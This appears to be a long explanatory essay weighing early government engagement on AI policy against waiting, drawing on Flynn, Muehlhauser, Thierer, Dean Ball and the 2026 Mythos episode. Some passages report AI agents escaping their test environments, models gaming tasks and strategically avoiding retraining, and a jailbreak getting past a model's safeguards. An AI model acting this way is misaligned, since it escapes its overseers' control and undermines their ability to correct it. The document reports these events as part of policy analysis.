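# Is it worth working with governments on AI policy before we know how transformative AI will be built?

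## What is uncertain about transformative AI, and what working with governments involves

AI policy is the laws, agencies, standards and agreements through which governments try to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate about it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Many researchers, funders and officials think that AI could one day change the world about as much as industrialisation did, but nobody knows how developers will build such AI, in which decade, or how the change will affect people. People with time or money to spend on AI policy therefore have to decide whether to work with governments now or leave most of that work until the technology is clearer. Some would hold back because they fear doing harm by accident or because they trust markets to handle most of the change. Others want governments to prepare by hiring experts and gathering information,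 and still others want binding limits on the most powerful systems as soon as possible.

### Transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. The definition specifies AI's effect on the world and leaves its design open. In a more detailed version, Karnofsky described systems that would probably qualify, such as one that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then transforms the world, or one that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. He also counted AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if it became the main driver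 of such a change.

The term "transformative AI" is deliberately broader than two better-known ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence means one that greatly exceeds people in almost every domain. A system that sped up science enormously but could do little else might be transformative without being either.

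Readers often underestimate the scale of change that "transformative AI" refers to. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the industrial revolution moved them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. The concept's boundaries are still vague, however. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four existing definitions and finds them all somewhat ambiguous. Two officials who claim to be preparing for transformative AI may have quite different events in mind, and people could still be arguing about whether it has arrived some years after it has.

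### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

A person who rolls a fair die does not know which number will come up, but knows nearly everything else that matters. There are six outcomes, each with a one-in-six chance. A ticket that pays $60 on a four is worth $10 on average, and two people who disagree about that can check by rolling the die a few hundred times.

Unlike the odds of a die roll, the probability of transformative AI is itself uncertain. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and described that view as moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the figure at 1% or more. He also quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought that AI "turning evil" might lie hundreds or thousands of years away. The two men were forecasting different events, which is typical of such disputes. They also had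 different views of how AI research advances, and no one can rerun the twenty years to find out whose view was better. Even if they had agreed on a date, they might have disagreed about whether the result would be welcome.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research institute RAND, uses the term deep uncertainty for situations like this, where analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the main forces relate to one another, what probabilities to assign, or how to value the possible results. The usual method for choosing under risk, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and picks the option with the best total, then lacks reliable inputs. Lempert and his co-authors warned that a policy tuned to the single best guess may fail when a surprise comes. Deep uncertainty is still far from total ignorance. Karnofsky's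 lower bound of 1% is a weak claim, but it was enough to influence how his organisation spent its money.

### How, when and with what effects

Three things are unknown about transformative AI, and different policies depend on different ones.

**How developers will build it.** For more than a decade, better models came mostly from larger training runs, the one-off computations in which models learn from data. In *What We Don’t Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, Macgillivray (2024) noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 took around 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and GPT-4 an estimated 66 times as many. He calculated that three more generations of such growth would take a large share of all the computing power on Earth for a considerable time. Progress might therefore come from elsewhere. Developers can let a finished model compute for longer on each question, which shifts computation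 from training to use. They can also hand AI research itself to AI. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) described the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of systems helps to build a more capable one, and saw an early version already under way in the code that current models write for their successors. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that cheap, fast experiments would encourage researchers to leave familiar designs and explore new ones. Automation would then speed up progress and make its direction harder to predict, and the decisive method could be one that nobody has thought of yet.

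It is just as unclear who will build transformative AI. When Macgillivray wrote, building a modern model from scratch cost more than $100 million, and if that trend continues, only a few firms in a few countries will be able to do it. But the team behind Vicuna had spent just $300 adapting a publicly available model, and claimed results not far below the leading systems of the time. If developers keep publishing open models, which anyone can run and modify, powerful AI could spread as easily as encryption software. If they switch to closed models, which stay on a company's servers, and costs keep rising, it could stay as scarce as nuclear weapons. A state might also take over. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts that the US government will bar private companies from this work and start its own "AGI Manhattan Project" in perhaps 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock, who recount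 his prediction, do not fully share his confidence.

These uncertainties affect whether governments should write rules for a handful of large developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This kind of compute threshold suits a world in which powerful AI comes from huge private training runs. It would miss many small developers building cheaply on open models, and a law about private companies may barely apply to a government's own project.

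Experts still disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive, and Karnofsky thought very high uncertainty was the only defensible position. The date matters to legislators considering, for example, a proposed federal bill on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), which would displace state laws on the same matter for three years, an effect known as pre-emption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports the objection of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Pre-emption would do the states little harm if transformative systems are twenty years off, and it would give companies one set of rules to follow. But if the systems arrive within the three years, it would restrict the states when they might most want to respond.

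**What it will do.** In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen explain the views of the funder Karnofsky had also written for. They think good outcomes are most likely, but worry about people using AI to design biological weapons, humans losing control of AI agents, and change too fast for institutions to absorb. Even the evidence on present systems can conflict. One group their organisation funded found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens, while another found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. The two studies looked at somewhat different conditions, so both may be right, but two officials who had each read a different one would come away with very different pictures of the risk. New abilities also arrive without warning. Macgillivray gives the example of three-digit addition and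 subtraction, at which models did no better than chance until, rather abruptly, they did much better.

Whether to ban the most powerful AI systems depends on their effects. AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The case for a ban is strong if such systems would probably escape human control. But Winter and Bullock argue that powerful AI in the right hands might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that nobody can yet establish scientifically whether the benefits would outweigh the risks.

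### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can easily steer a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee what it will do. By the time its harms are plain, businesses, habits and other technologies have developed around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. For example, a government could easily have shaped cars in 1900, but few people then imagined smog or suburbs. By 1960, when the smog was visible, whole cities depended on driving.

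Winter and Bullock describe the risks of both acting before the technology is understood and acting too late. As an example of the first, Congress wrote the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to deal with home taping, but the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Acting late is risky, they argue, because regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place, and governments need years to recruit scarce experts and set up secure testing. A government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably start too late.

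The dilemma has exceptions. When Congress created fuel-efficiency standards in 1975, it did not know whether carmakers could meet them. As Macgillivray recounts, it set targets and left the engineering to industry and the Department of Transportation, and real-world fuel economy almost doubled by 2022, even though the standards did not change from 1985 to 2011. Legislators can evidently regulate a technology without knowing how it will develop if they know what result they want and can measure it. Measurement is a large part of the difficulty with transformative AI, because nobody has an equivalent of miles per gallon for the danger of losing control of an AI system.

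The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, only on 2 August 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Winter and Bullock add that people are bad at taking exponential growth seriously. For over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

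Even if a legislature could pass laws overnight, which would solve the pacing problem, it would still not know which laws to pass. If AI begins to automate its own research, both problems get worse, because the technology would move faster and in less predictable directions.

### What working with governments involves

Policy engagement is work meant to affect what governments do, from conversations with officials to criminal statutes. In its lightest form, people inform officials. In August 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments at several organisations, the legal research institute LawAI and a Washington think tank held a two-hour event on the failures, with a member of Congress as keynote speaker (LawAI, 2026). Others place expert staff, for example through fellowships that prepare people early in their careers for jobs in government offices (Berger and Oehlsen).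 Others build institutions, which can be small. The EU unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff as its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Policy engagement also includes supporting or opposing legislation. Some legal requirements mainly produce information, such as the AI Act's requirement that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models report serious incidents. Others restrict what developers may do, through licences, mandatory safeguards or bans. In May 2026, CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

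Uncertainty matters more for some of these activities than for others, because they require different amounts of foresight and some are harder to undo. An adviser can correct a mistaken briefing a month later. But the drafters of a licensing law have to decide in advance which systems are dangerous and who will build them, and if they guess wrong, companies and the public live with the error until a legislature repeals it. It may also be unclear whether a policy would do good or harm on balance, which is called sign uncertainty. Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post in which Muehlhauser asked whether tighter rules in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them, for instance by favouring development in states with lower safety standards. The funder responded at the time by spending on academic research, new institutions and training.

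Up to a point, reporting duties are more useful the less regulators know about AI's dangers. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, LawAI argues that these duties protect regulators against "unknown unknowns", dangers in a model that the regulator has no other way to learn about. But the duty in the AI Act depends on how a serious incident is defined, and a definition written today may not cover the incidents of 2030.

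The lighter work also depends on forecasts. Winter and Bullock, who favour building government capacity, acknowledge that their advice assumes transformative AI may come and will probably have military as well as civilian uses. A mistaken briefing can still do harm even if the adviser corrects it later, because the official may already have put its contents into a bill.

### Governments in late 2026

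Governments are already making AI policy, and staying out of it does not postpone their choices, so what to work on is as pressing a question as whether to start. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. But *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills introduced by state lawmakers in 2025 and almost 150 enacted; CCIA counted slightly fewer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that members of both parties have since launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, but suggests that the states may still move faster than Congress. AP lists safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident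 reports among the leading federal proposals, with no consensus yet on which will survive. In the EU, a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The European Commission also plans formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's escaped agents, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, but the Commission confirms only that it has asked both companies for information. The US and China have agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

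## The case for holding back

People want to hold back for two quite different reasons. Some believe that nobody yet knows which policies would help, so they want research done before anyone lobbies for a law. Others trust markets, courts and existing law to deal with AI's harms as they appear, and expect rules written in advance to do more harm than good. The two groups have little else in common, and some people who have argued for waiting are very worried about advanced AI.

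### Waiting for strategic clarity

Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued for waiting in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). He was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them wanted to work on AI policy, but Flynn told them that most, however talented, could not yet contribute directly.

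Flynn thought the research was stuck. Nobody had properly worked out, for example, how an AI arms race might unfold or whether the world would be safer with one leading AI power or several, and the questions were too entangled for ordinary researchers to make progress on them. He coined the term "disentanglement research" for the work of sorting out such a field. In an example suggested by Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft, a researcher might map the plausible ways for AI to develop, from steady improvement to a sudden jump far past human ability, and ask which policies suit each one. With a good map, researchers could say that a policy helps in scenarios A and B but not in C. Flynn expected this work to produce questions that other researchers could answer, and their answers to lead to a strategy and then to concrete policies.

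Until then, Flynn thought most proposals were premature. He did not think anyone could say whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether a country should have a national AI lab, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. He also feared path dependence, the tendency of early choices to narrow later ones. If advocates win a law and then find that it does harm, they must go back to the same legislators and ask for the opposite. He added that an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. Thoughtful people had given him at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and antitrust enforcement might be bad in this field, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be good. Nobody held these views firmly, and Flynn found them very counter-intuitive, but they made him doubt political rules of thumb that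 had worked well elsewhere.

He made exceptions for three things governments could do, which were to fund safety research, commit themselves to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, paying for joint research projects between countries, sited somewhere fairly neutral and open to any state that wanted to join. Miles Brundage, another AI policy researcher, doubted that even these recommendations would hold up once someone filled in the details. He agreed that arms races are probably bad, but said there are many ways to prevent one and nobody knew which was best. He also warned that a big new international project might leak information and politicise the subject. Governments could instead subsidise existing developers that open themselves to inspection, he suggested, though this would have drawbacks too. His objection also applies to other lists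 of safe recommendations, including much more recent ones, because people can agree on a goal without knowing whether a given policy would advance it.

Flynn urged people to study, build careers and find influential jobs, above all in the US federal government, because a short period might come when many of them would have to act at once. His advice to wait applied much more to policy proposals than to careers, and his views on careers were close to those of people who want governments to prepare.

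### When success might do harm

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, raised a less familiar risk than grants that achieve nothing. In the 2020 post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, he worried that a grant could achieve its goal and still leave the world worse off. He was unsure whether faster AI development or tighter regulation would do more good than harm. Faster development might bring economic growth that makes politics less zero-sum, but it would also leave less time to build and test safeguards.

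He used an example to show how much a risk of harm can reduce a grant's value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. A second grant of the same size has the same chance of success, a 40% chance of producing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. Although the second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, it is worth only half as much as the first, so a funder with better options may well turn it down.

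The same sums show why research might be worth waiting for. If research could tell the funder in advance which outcome the second grant would have, the funder would withhold the money in the harmful cases, and the expected value would return to 40 units. Even without that answer, the grant is worth 20 units, so a policy of uncertain sign can still have positive expected value. Open Philanthropy could spend its money on something else, but a legislator who has to vote on a bill next week does not have that option.

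Muehlhauser opened his post with the effort to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, two American foundations funded a study of what might happen to them. After a briefing on the study, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar introduced a programme that year to help secure and dismantle the arsenal. By 2013 it had got rid of more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the example only to show how much technology governance can achieve, but it differs from AI policy in that hardly anyone doubted the goal was good.

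Open Philanthropy had few clear goals. It paid for research and training, and it supported advocacy for a few aims that Muehlhauser had come to trust, such as better methods for gaining high confidence in how advanced AI systems will behave.

Judgements about whether a policy would help or harm can reverse within a year. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote that he had once weakly favoured subsidies for American chipmaking and AI research, but that newer analyses had led him to weakly expect net harm, partly because the subsidies would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind again. People who work on the subject still have this difficulty. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh wrote that some proposals look great until one traces their effects through a concrete scenario, and he found near-term policy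 confusing apart from two recommendations.

### The hazard of telling officials

Even a briefing that proposes nothing could do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. Anyone who warns a defence ministry about transformative AI must first explain why it would be so powerful. Officials focused on rival states may remember only the power, so the briefing could encourage the race that the adviser wanted to prevent. Flynn counted hazards of attention among the questions that researchers had yet to untangle, and one of the odd arguments he had heard was that drawing wide attention to AI's problems might be a mistake.

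It is hard to know how often officials hear that AI is powerful but miss that it is dangerous, but some hear both. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Wall Street Journal that AI's "ultimate threat" was that somebody might stumble into something ten times worse than Covid. He also said that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over." He evidently understood the danger but still wanted to win the race.

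The hazard also shrinks once other people have drawn attention to AI's power. In September 2017, the month of Flynn's post, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A reader, klevanoff, who claimed an inside view of Washington, commented under the post that policymakers there had paid little attention to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, but had definitely noticed Putin's remark. If people worried about safety had stayed silent, those officials would still have heard about AI, but first from someone with other priorities. Since first impressions tend to stick, klevanoff thought it better to introduce policymakers to AI as a question of safety than as one of military advantage. The hazard remains serious for information that is not yet public, such as a new way to build a dangerous system.

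### Replies to the argument for waiting

klevanoff agreed with much of what Flynn wrote but objected to the consensus on inaction. Other people would go on making policy, and most of them would care less about rigour or human welfare. If early choices narrow later ones, then choices made by those people do so too. People who turn up early also gain contacts and standing, and latecomers find the seats taken. Inaction by AI strategists, klevanoff wrote, "will mean the implementation of less considered policy." This turns Flynn's own premise against him, because path dependence is a reason for caution only if nobody else is about to set the path. With more than a thousand AI bills going through American state legislatures in a single year, somebody plainly is.

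klevanoff also argued that some problems, perhaps including AI strategy, never become clear enough for confident recommendations, so it is better to make small, reversible mistakes early and learn from them. But klevanoff admitted that one may not know beforehand which mistakes are reversible. Another commenter, with experience of the medical establishment, doubted that clever outsiders could work out a strategy by reasoning alone. The commenter said that if ten smart effective altruists theorised about that establishment, they would produce nonsense that an insider could refute in minutes, and that governments are just as complicated. On that view, working with officials is partly how one gets the knowledge that Flynn wanted to have first.

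Research in the years after 2017 did not settle matters as hoped. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser reported that he and several others had tried for years to reach strategic clarity, and that it was not obvious they had much more of it than when they started. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field. They agreed on very little, perhaps less than a few years earlier, and disagreed about whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. This is one person's account of a small field, but he was looking for good grants to make, so he had good reason to notice an answer.

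Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed". He gives no reason in the post or the comments, so it is unclear whether he changed his mind about waiting, the career advice, or something else.

More is known about why Open Philanthropy changed course. By April 2023 Muehlhauser was prepared to name twelve policies that he tentatively favoured, among them licences for developing frontier models, tracking of advanced chips, compulsory incident reports and an emergency power switch for large computing clusters. He thought that the US generally over-regulates. But half of the AI experts who had answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and he thought that this justified ambitious rules. He warned that none of the twelve had received enough scrutiny and that they could still turn out to do net harm. (He was also an unpaid member of the board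 of Anthropic, one of the companies that such rules would cover, and held no shares in it.)

Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2025 that AI had advanced very fast since the early days. The heads of the leading companies were saying publicly that catastrophic risk from AI should be a global priority, and prominent researchers had moved into safety work. Experiments had also shown models finding ways to score well without doing the task and behaving strategically to avoid retraining. The funder now supports tests for dangerous capabilities, work on public awareness, and research into if-then commitments, under which a developer must add safeguards if its model shows a given ability. Berger and Oehlsen also see value in some proposals to require large developers to follow safety practices, such as California's SB 53, though they do not say which of these the funder has paid for. They often criticize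 rules aimed at smaller harms and are still substantially uncertain about which policies work.

Flynn was therefore partly right that time would help, though most of what Berger and Oehlsen list is events and experiments rather than the conceptual research he had in mind. They also note that, in the meantime, AI's growing economic importance has created a well-financed opposition to many safety efforts, which fits klevanoff's prediction that latecomers would have less influence. Whether waiting can bring the remaining answers before they are needed depends on how soon transformative AI arrives.

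### Permissionless innovation and the lesson of nuclear power

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer gave the best-known statement of the market view in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that governments should by default allow people to experiment with new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to restrict an invention must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Otherwise, society should deal with problems as they come up, through lawsuits, contracts, consumer protection law and competition. Thierer warned that policy based on fear of the worst outcomes would also prevent the best ones. His main example is the internet, which the Clinton administration chose in 1997 to leave largely to private initiative.

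Deep uncertainty helps this argument in one respect. A judge hearing an injury case can examine evidence of what has already happened, while a legislature writing rules for machines that do not exist has to predict the harms. If nobody can foresee the harms, nobody can foresee the benefits either, so people may never notice what they lost to a bad rule.

People often cite nuclear power as an example of such losses. Critics of its regulation argue that safety rules made reactors so slow and expensive to build that utilities burned coal and gas instead, and smoke from fossil fuels has killed far more people than reactors have. How much regulation added to the cost is disputed. The evidence from Japan is clearer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it shut down its reactors and turned to fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the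 economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people then used less energy in very cold weather, and that the additional deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself.

Their result shows that precaution can kill, and anyone proposing limits on AI should take it seriously. But we cannot infer from it how to treat a technology whose worst accident might be far larger than Fukushima. Thierer's approach works well when harms first appear on a small scale, the injured can identify who hurt them, and the company responsible can afford to pay. No court can make a bankrupt developer compensate the victims of a pandemic, and a developer who knows this has less reason to be careful. His principle permits restrictions when someone makes a compelling case for serious harm, but people disagree about how strong that case is for transformative AI.

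The history of nuclear power is also awkward for believers in markets, because the US government never left the technology to private initiative. Congress made it a government monopoly in 1946, with the bomb in mind, and didn't let private companies own reactors until 1954, and then only under licence.

### Dean Ball's cautious version

Dean Ball opposes most early regulation, though he takes transformative AI seriously. According to 80,000 Hours, he was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. He told its interviewer that he feared people would lock themselves "in to some suboptimal dynamic" and bring about the world they were trying to avoid. In Wiblin's summary of that interview, Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within twenty years and considers AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat. He also thinks that a democratic government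 is "sort of meant to be reactive". Ball has since announced, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he has joined the company to build a team on frontier AI policy, so he now has a professional interest in the rules he writes about.

He set out his reasoning in *How I Approach AI Policy*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in September 2025. He wrote that transformative systems would need to pursue aims sensibly over long periods and learn lastingly from experience, and that current language models do neither. He guessed that developers would first close both gaps between 2029 and 2035, but an earlier or much later date would not have surprised him. A guess like that might sometimes affect his personal decisions, but he wants much more confidence before he recommends a policy that could affect millions of people, since every law locks in its writers'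 assumptions.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models, was a practical test of this standard. Ball opposed the bill. He suspected that models would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks but was not confident enough about when or how. He said that models were still too poor at reflecting on their work and catching their own mistakes, and he publicly committed to changing his position if that improved. OpenAI then released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and after trying it for a few weeks Ball decided that it was the breakthrough he had described. A year later he supported the bill's successor, SB 53.

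This is the most honest way to hold back, because Ball said in advance what evidence would change his mind and then changed it. The timing is more worrying, because OpenAI released o1 about two weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The evidence arrived while the bill could still become law, but Ball needed a few more weeks to be sure of it. No disaster happened during the extra year. Ball would add that the year also spared California a poor law, because he thinks the bill's compute thresholds were already out of date when Newsom vetoed it.

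A reader of Ball's newsletter raised a different objection. Ball himself predicts that AI politics will become coarser and more populist as the technology spreads. If so, people who wait for better knowledge may learn what to do at about the time legislatures become unable to do it. Ball's partial answer is to pursue "no regrets" policies in the meantime, which make sense whether or not transformative AI arrives. He defended the Action Plan on those grounds against critics who thought it avoided hard choices.

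### Private governance

Ball (2025) also proposed an alternative to a regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify AI developers that choose to take part. In return, the law would protect those developers from tort claims (civil lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models.

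The idea builds on work by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who separates public choices from technical ones. Voters and their representatives should decide how much catastrophic risk to accept, but judging whether a particular model meets that standard takes expertise that legislatures lack. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman of Fathom discussed a California bill, SB 813, under which public bodies would set the safety outcomes and competing private certifiers would write and enforce the detailed standards. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version in which a commission sets a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for auditors to apply. If the certifiers can revise their methods without a new statute, the rules might keep up with the technology.

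Private governance is only a partial form of holding back, because a legislature has to create the liability shield and some public body has to decide who may certify. The shield also removes part of the protection that Thierer relies on, because it stops some victims from suing after they are harmed. Their protection would depend instead on the quality of the certifiers, which competition could lower. Developers would presumably pay for their certificates and choose who issues them, much as banks once chose the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. A strict overseer could prevent that, but would need much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to draw from outside government.

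The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* accepts private governance for most technologies but not for AI. California has adopted a version of private AI governance anyway. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, reported that the state had passed a law in September creating a framework for "Independent Verification Organizations", which can test frontier models before release. He thought such laws go out of date almost immediately. It is too early to know whether the private testers will be any quicker.

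### Mythos and regulation in a hurry

Even if Thierer is right that governments ought to leave AI alone until it does harm, they may not do so, because no state will ignore a technology that could help it or its enemies fight. If regulation is coming anyway, those who hold back are choosing to leave its design to whoever is in office when people become alarmed. Something like this happened in the United States in 2026.

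In early April Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company restricted who could use it. Until then, Rinehart (2026) writes in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, developers could train, test and release models freely, and the administration firmly favored innovation. Within weeks the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more customers access. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no threshold for when to do so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have further damaged its relationship with the government.

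On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models before release. Frazier notes that the order expressly stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ball's *Leviathan Waking* (Hyperdimensional, 2026) describes what came next. Anthropic released Fable, a commercial version of Mythos with heavy safeguards. Officials learned of a jailbreak that got around some of those safeguards and demanded that the company withdraw the model. When it did not, the government imposed export controls that barred anyone who was not a "U.S. person" from using either model. Anthropic could not check who qualified, so it switched both models off worldwide. All this had happened by 16 June, two weeks after the order. At the end of the month, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American institutions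 but did not mention Fable, according to Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026).

The haste cost developers money. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Ball explained that developers recover their costs in the few months before competitors catch up with a new model, and each week of delay shortens that period. The new arrangement didn't please supporters of regulation either. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objected that the president had created the equivalent of a licensing regime in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

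Hashim blamed the absence of earlier rules. Researchers had warned for years that models would become relevant to national security and had proposed many frameworks, but legislators had been slow and members of the administration had dismissed the idea. The episode is strong evidence that governments won't leave powerful AI to the market, but weaker evidence that an earlier law would have gone better. Anthropic and the administration were already enemies, and officials who so quickly sidestepped the spirit of their own order might have found a way around a statute too. A law from 2024 might also have set its limits by training computation, which doesn't measure how serious a jailbreak is. A defender of existing law could claim partial success, since the export rules took a worrying model offline within days, although they did so by cutting off harmless users as well.

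The episode moved Ball partly away from simply holding back. According to Lawfare, he had earlier proposed a voluntary period for the government to "kick the tires" of new models. In June he called for Congress to pass a law restraining the government as well as the companies. He admires the legal limits on the US Food and Drug Administration, though he does not want an equivalent agency for AI. The FDA can reject a drug only on grounds that Congress has listed, must explain its decision in writing, and must defend it in court if the company appeals. Ball would still leave technical judgements, such as how dangerous a particular jailbreak is, to private bodies under public oversight. Congress would first have to decide which models the law covers and what counts as grounds for stopping one, which would require the sort of early policy work that Flynn wanted to put off.

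## The case for preparing now: government capacity, open options and resilience

Flynn wanted researchers to work out which policies would help before anyone asked governments to adopt them. People who want governments to prepare now agree with him that nobody can yet write good rules for transformative AI. But they think governments can prepare in the meantime by hiring people who understand the technology, finding out about problems early and protecting the public against many kinds of damage. These steps require less foresight than a licensing law, but they still require some, and two of the best-known proposals are based on very different expectations about the future.

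### Institutions that can decide later

In August 2019 a policy professional posting as weeatquince published an early version of the argument, *AI & Policy 1/3*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author, who knew British government best, started with methods that governments already use when they cannot foresee the future. The UK's Climate Change Act sets carbon targets but lets later governments choose how to meet them. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regularly meet to review it. The Office for National Statistics gathers data that ministers will need whatever they decide.

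weeatquince drew two strategies from such examples. Legislators can fix the things that ought to stay the same and keep everything else flexible, or they can give their successors the information, staff and incentives to decide well. The author could not say what a law on transformative AI ought to fix, which left the other strategy. It might mean an AI regulator with expert staff and some independence from ministers, standards of competence and conduct for senior people at technology firms (banks already had them), and an outside check on how the armed forces use AI. weeatquince was wary of untested designs, including "regulatory markets", the kind of competition between private regulators that Hadfield favours.

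The author also placed policies on a scale from general reforms, which help a government make better decisions about everything, to specific ones, such as a small change that one well-placed official could make with a clear effect on how transformative AI develops. A well-chosen specific policy will usually achieve more, but in 2019 few people could name a good one, and pressing for one risked telling officials how powerful AI might become. General reforms avoid much of that problem, although they can also do harm. For example, officials with better access to science may use it to build more dangerous weapons. weeatquince saw no reason to think that all the best policies lie at one end of the scale, but leaned towards institutional reform because good specific policies were hard to find. *A policy professional’s perspective on preventing TAI risks*, by the same author, is more hopeful and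 argues that governments could already adopt some concrete measures.

weeatquince shared part of Flynn's caution, and thought advocates should hold off on any policy whose sign depended on an unsettled question. That advice did not cover choices that governments were already making. States from China to Tunisia were writing AI strategies on research funding, data, skills and regulation. Hardly any of them dealt with transformative AI, but they were creating the agencies and working habits with which those states would later face it.

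The post lists many ways it could be wrong. The evidence that good institutions make good decisions might be too weak, or might not carry over to a technology unlike any before it. A capable government might serve its own country at the world's expense, or help a leader become a dictator. Careful institutions decide slowly, so they could hold back the countries best able to handle transformative AI while a country less able to handle it developed it first. A regulator with too much power might provoke politicians into closing it. Governments might adopt good practice without prompting, in which case the advocates would have wasted their time. weeatquince described the conclusion's reliability as "medium" and worried most about motivated reasoning, because the areas the author judged most important were the ones they knew best.

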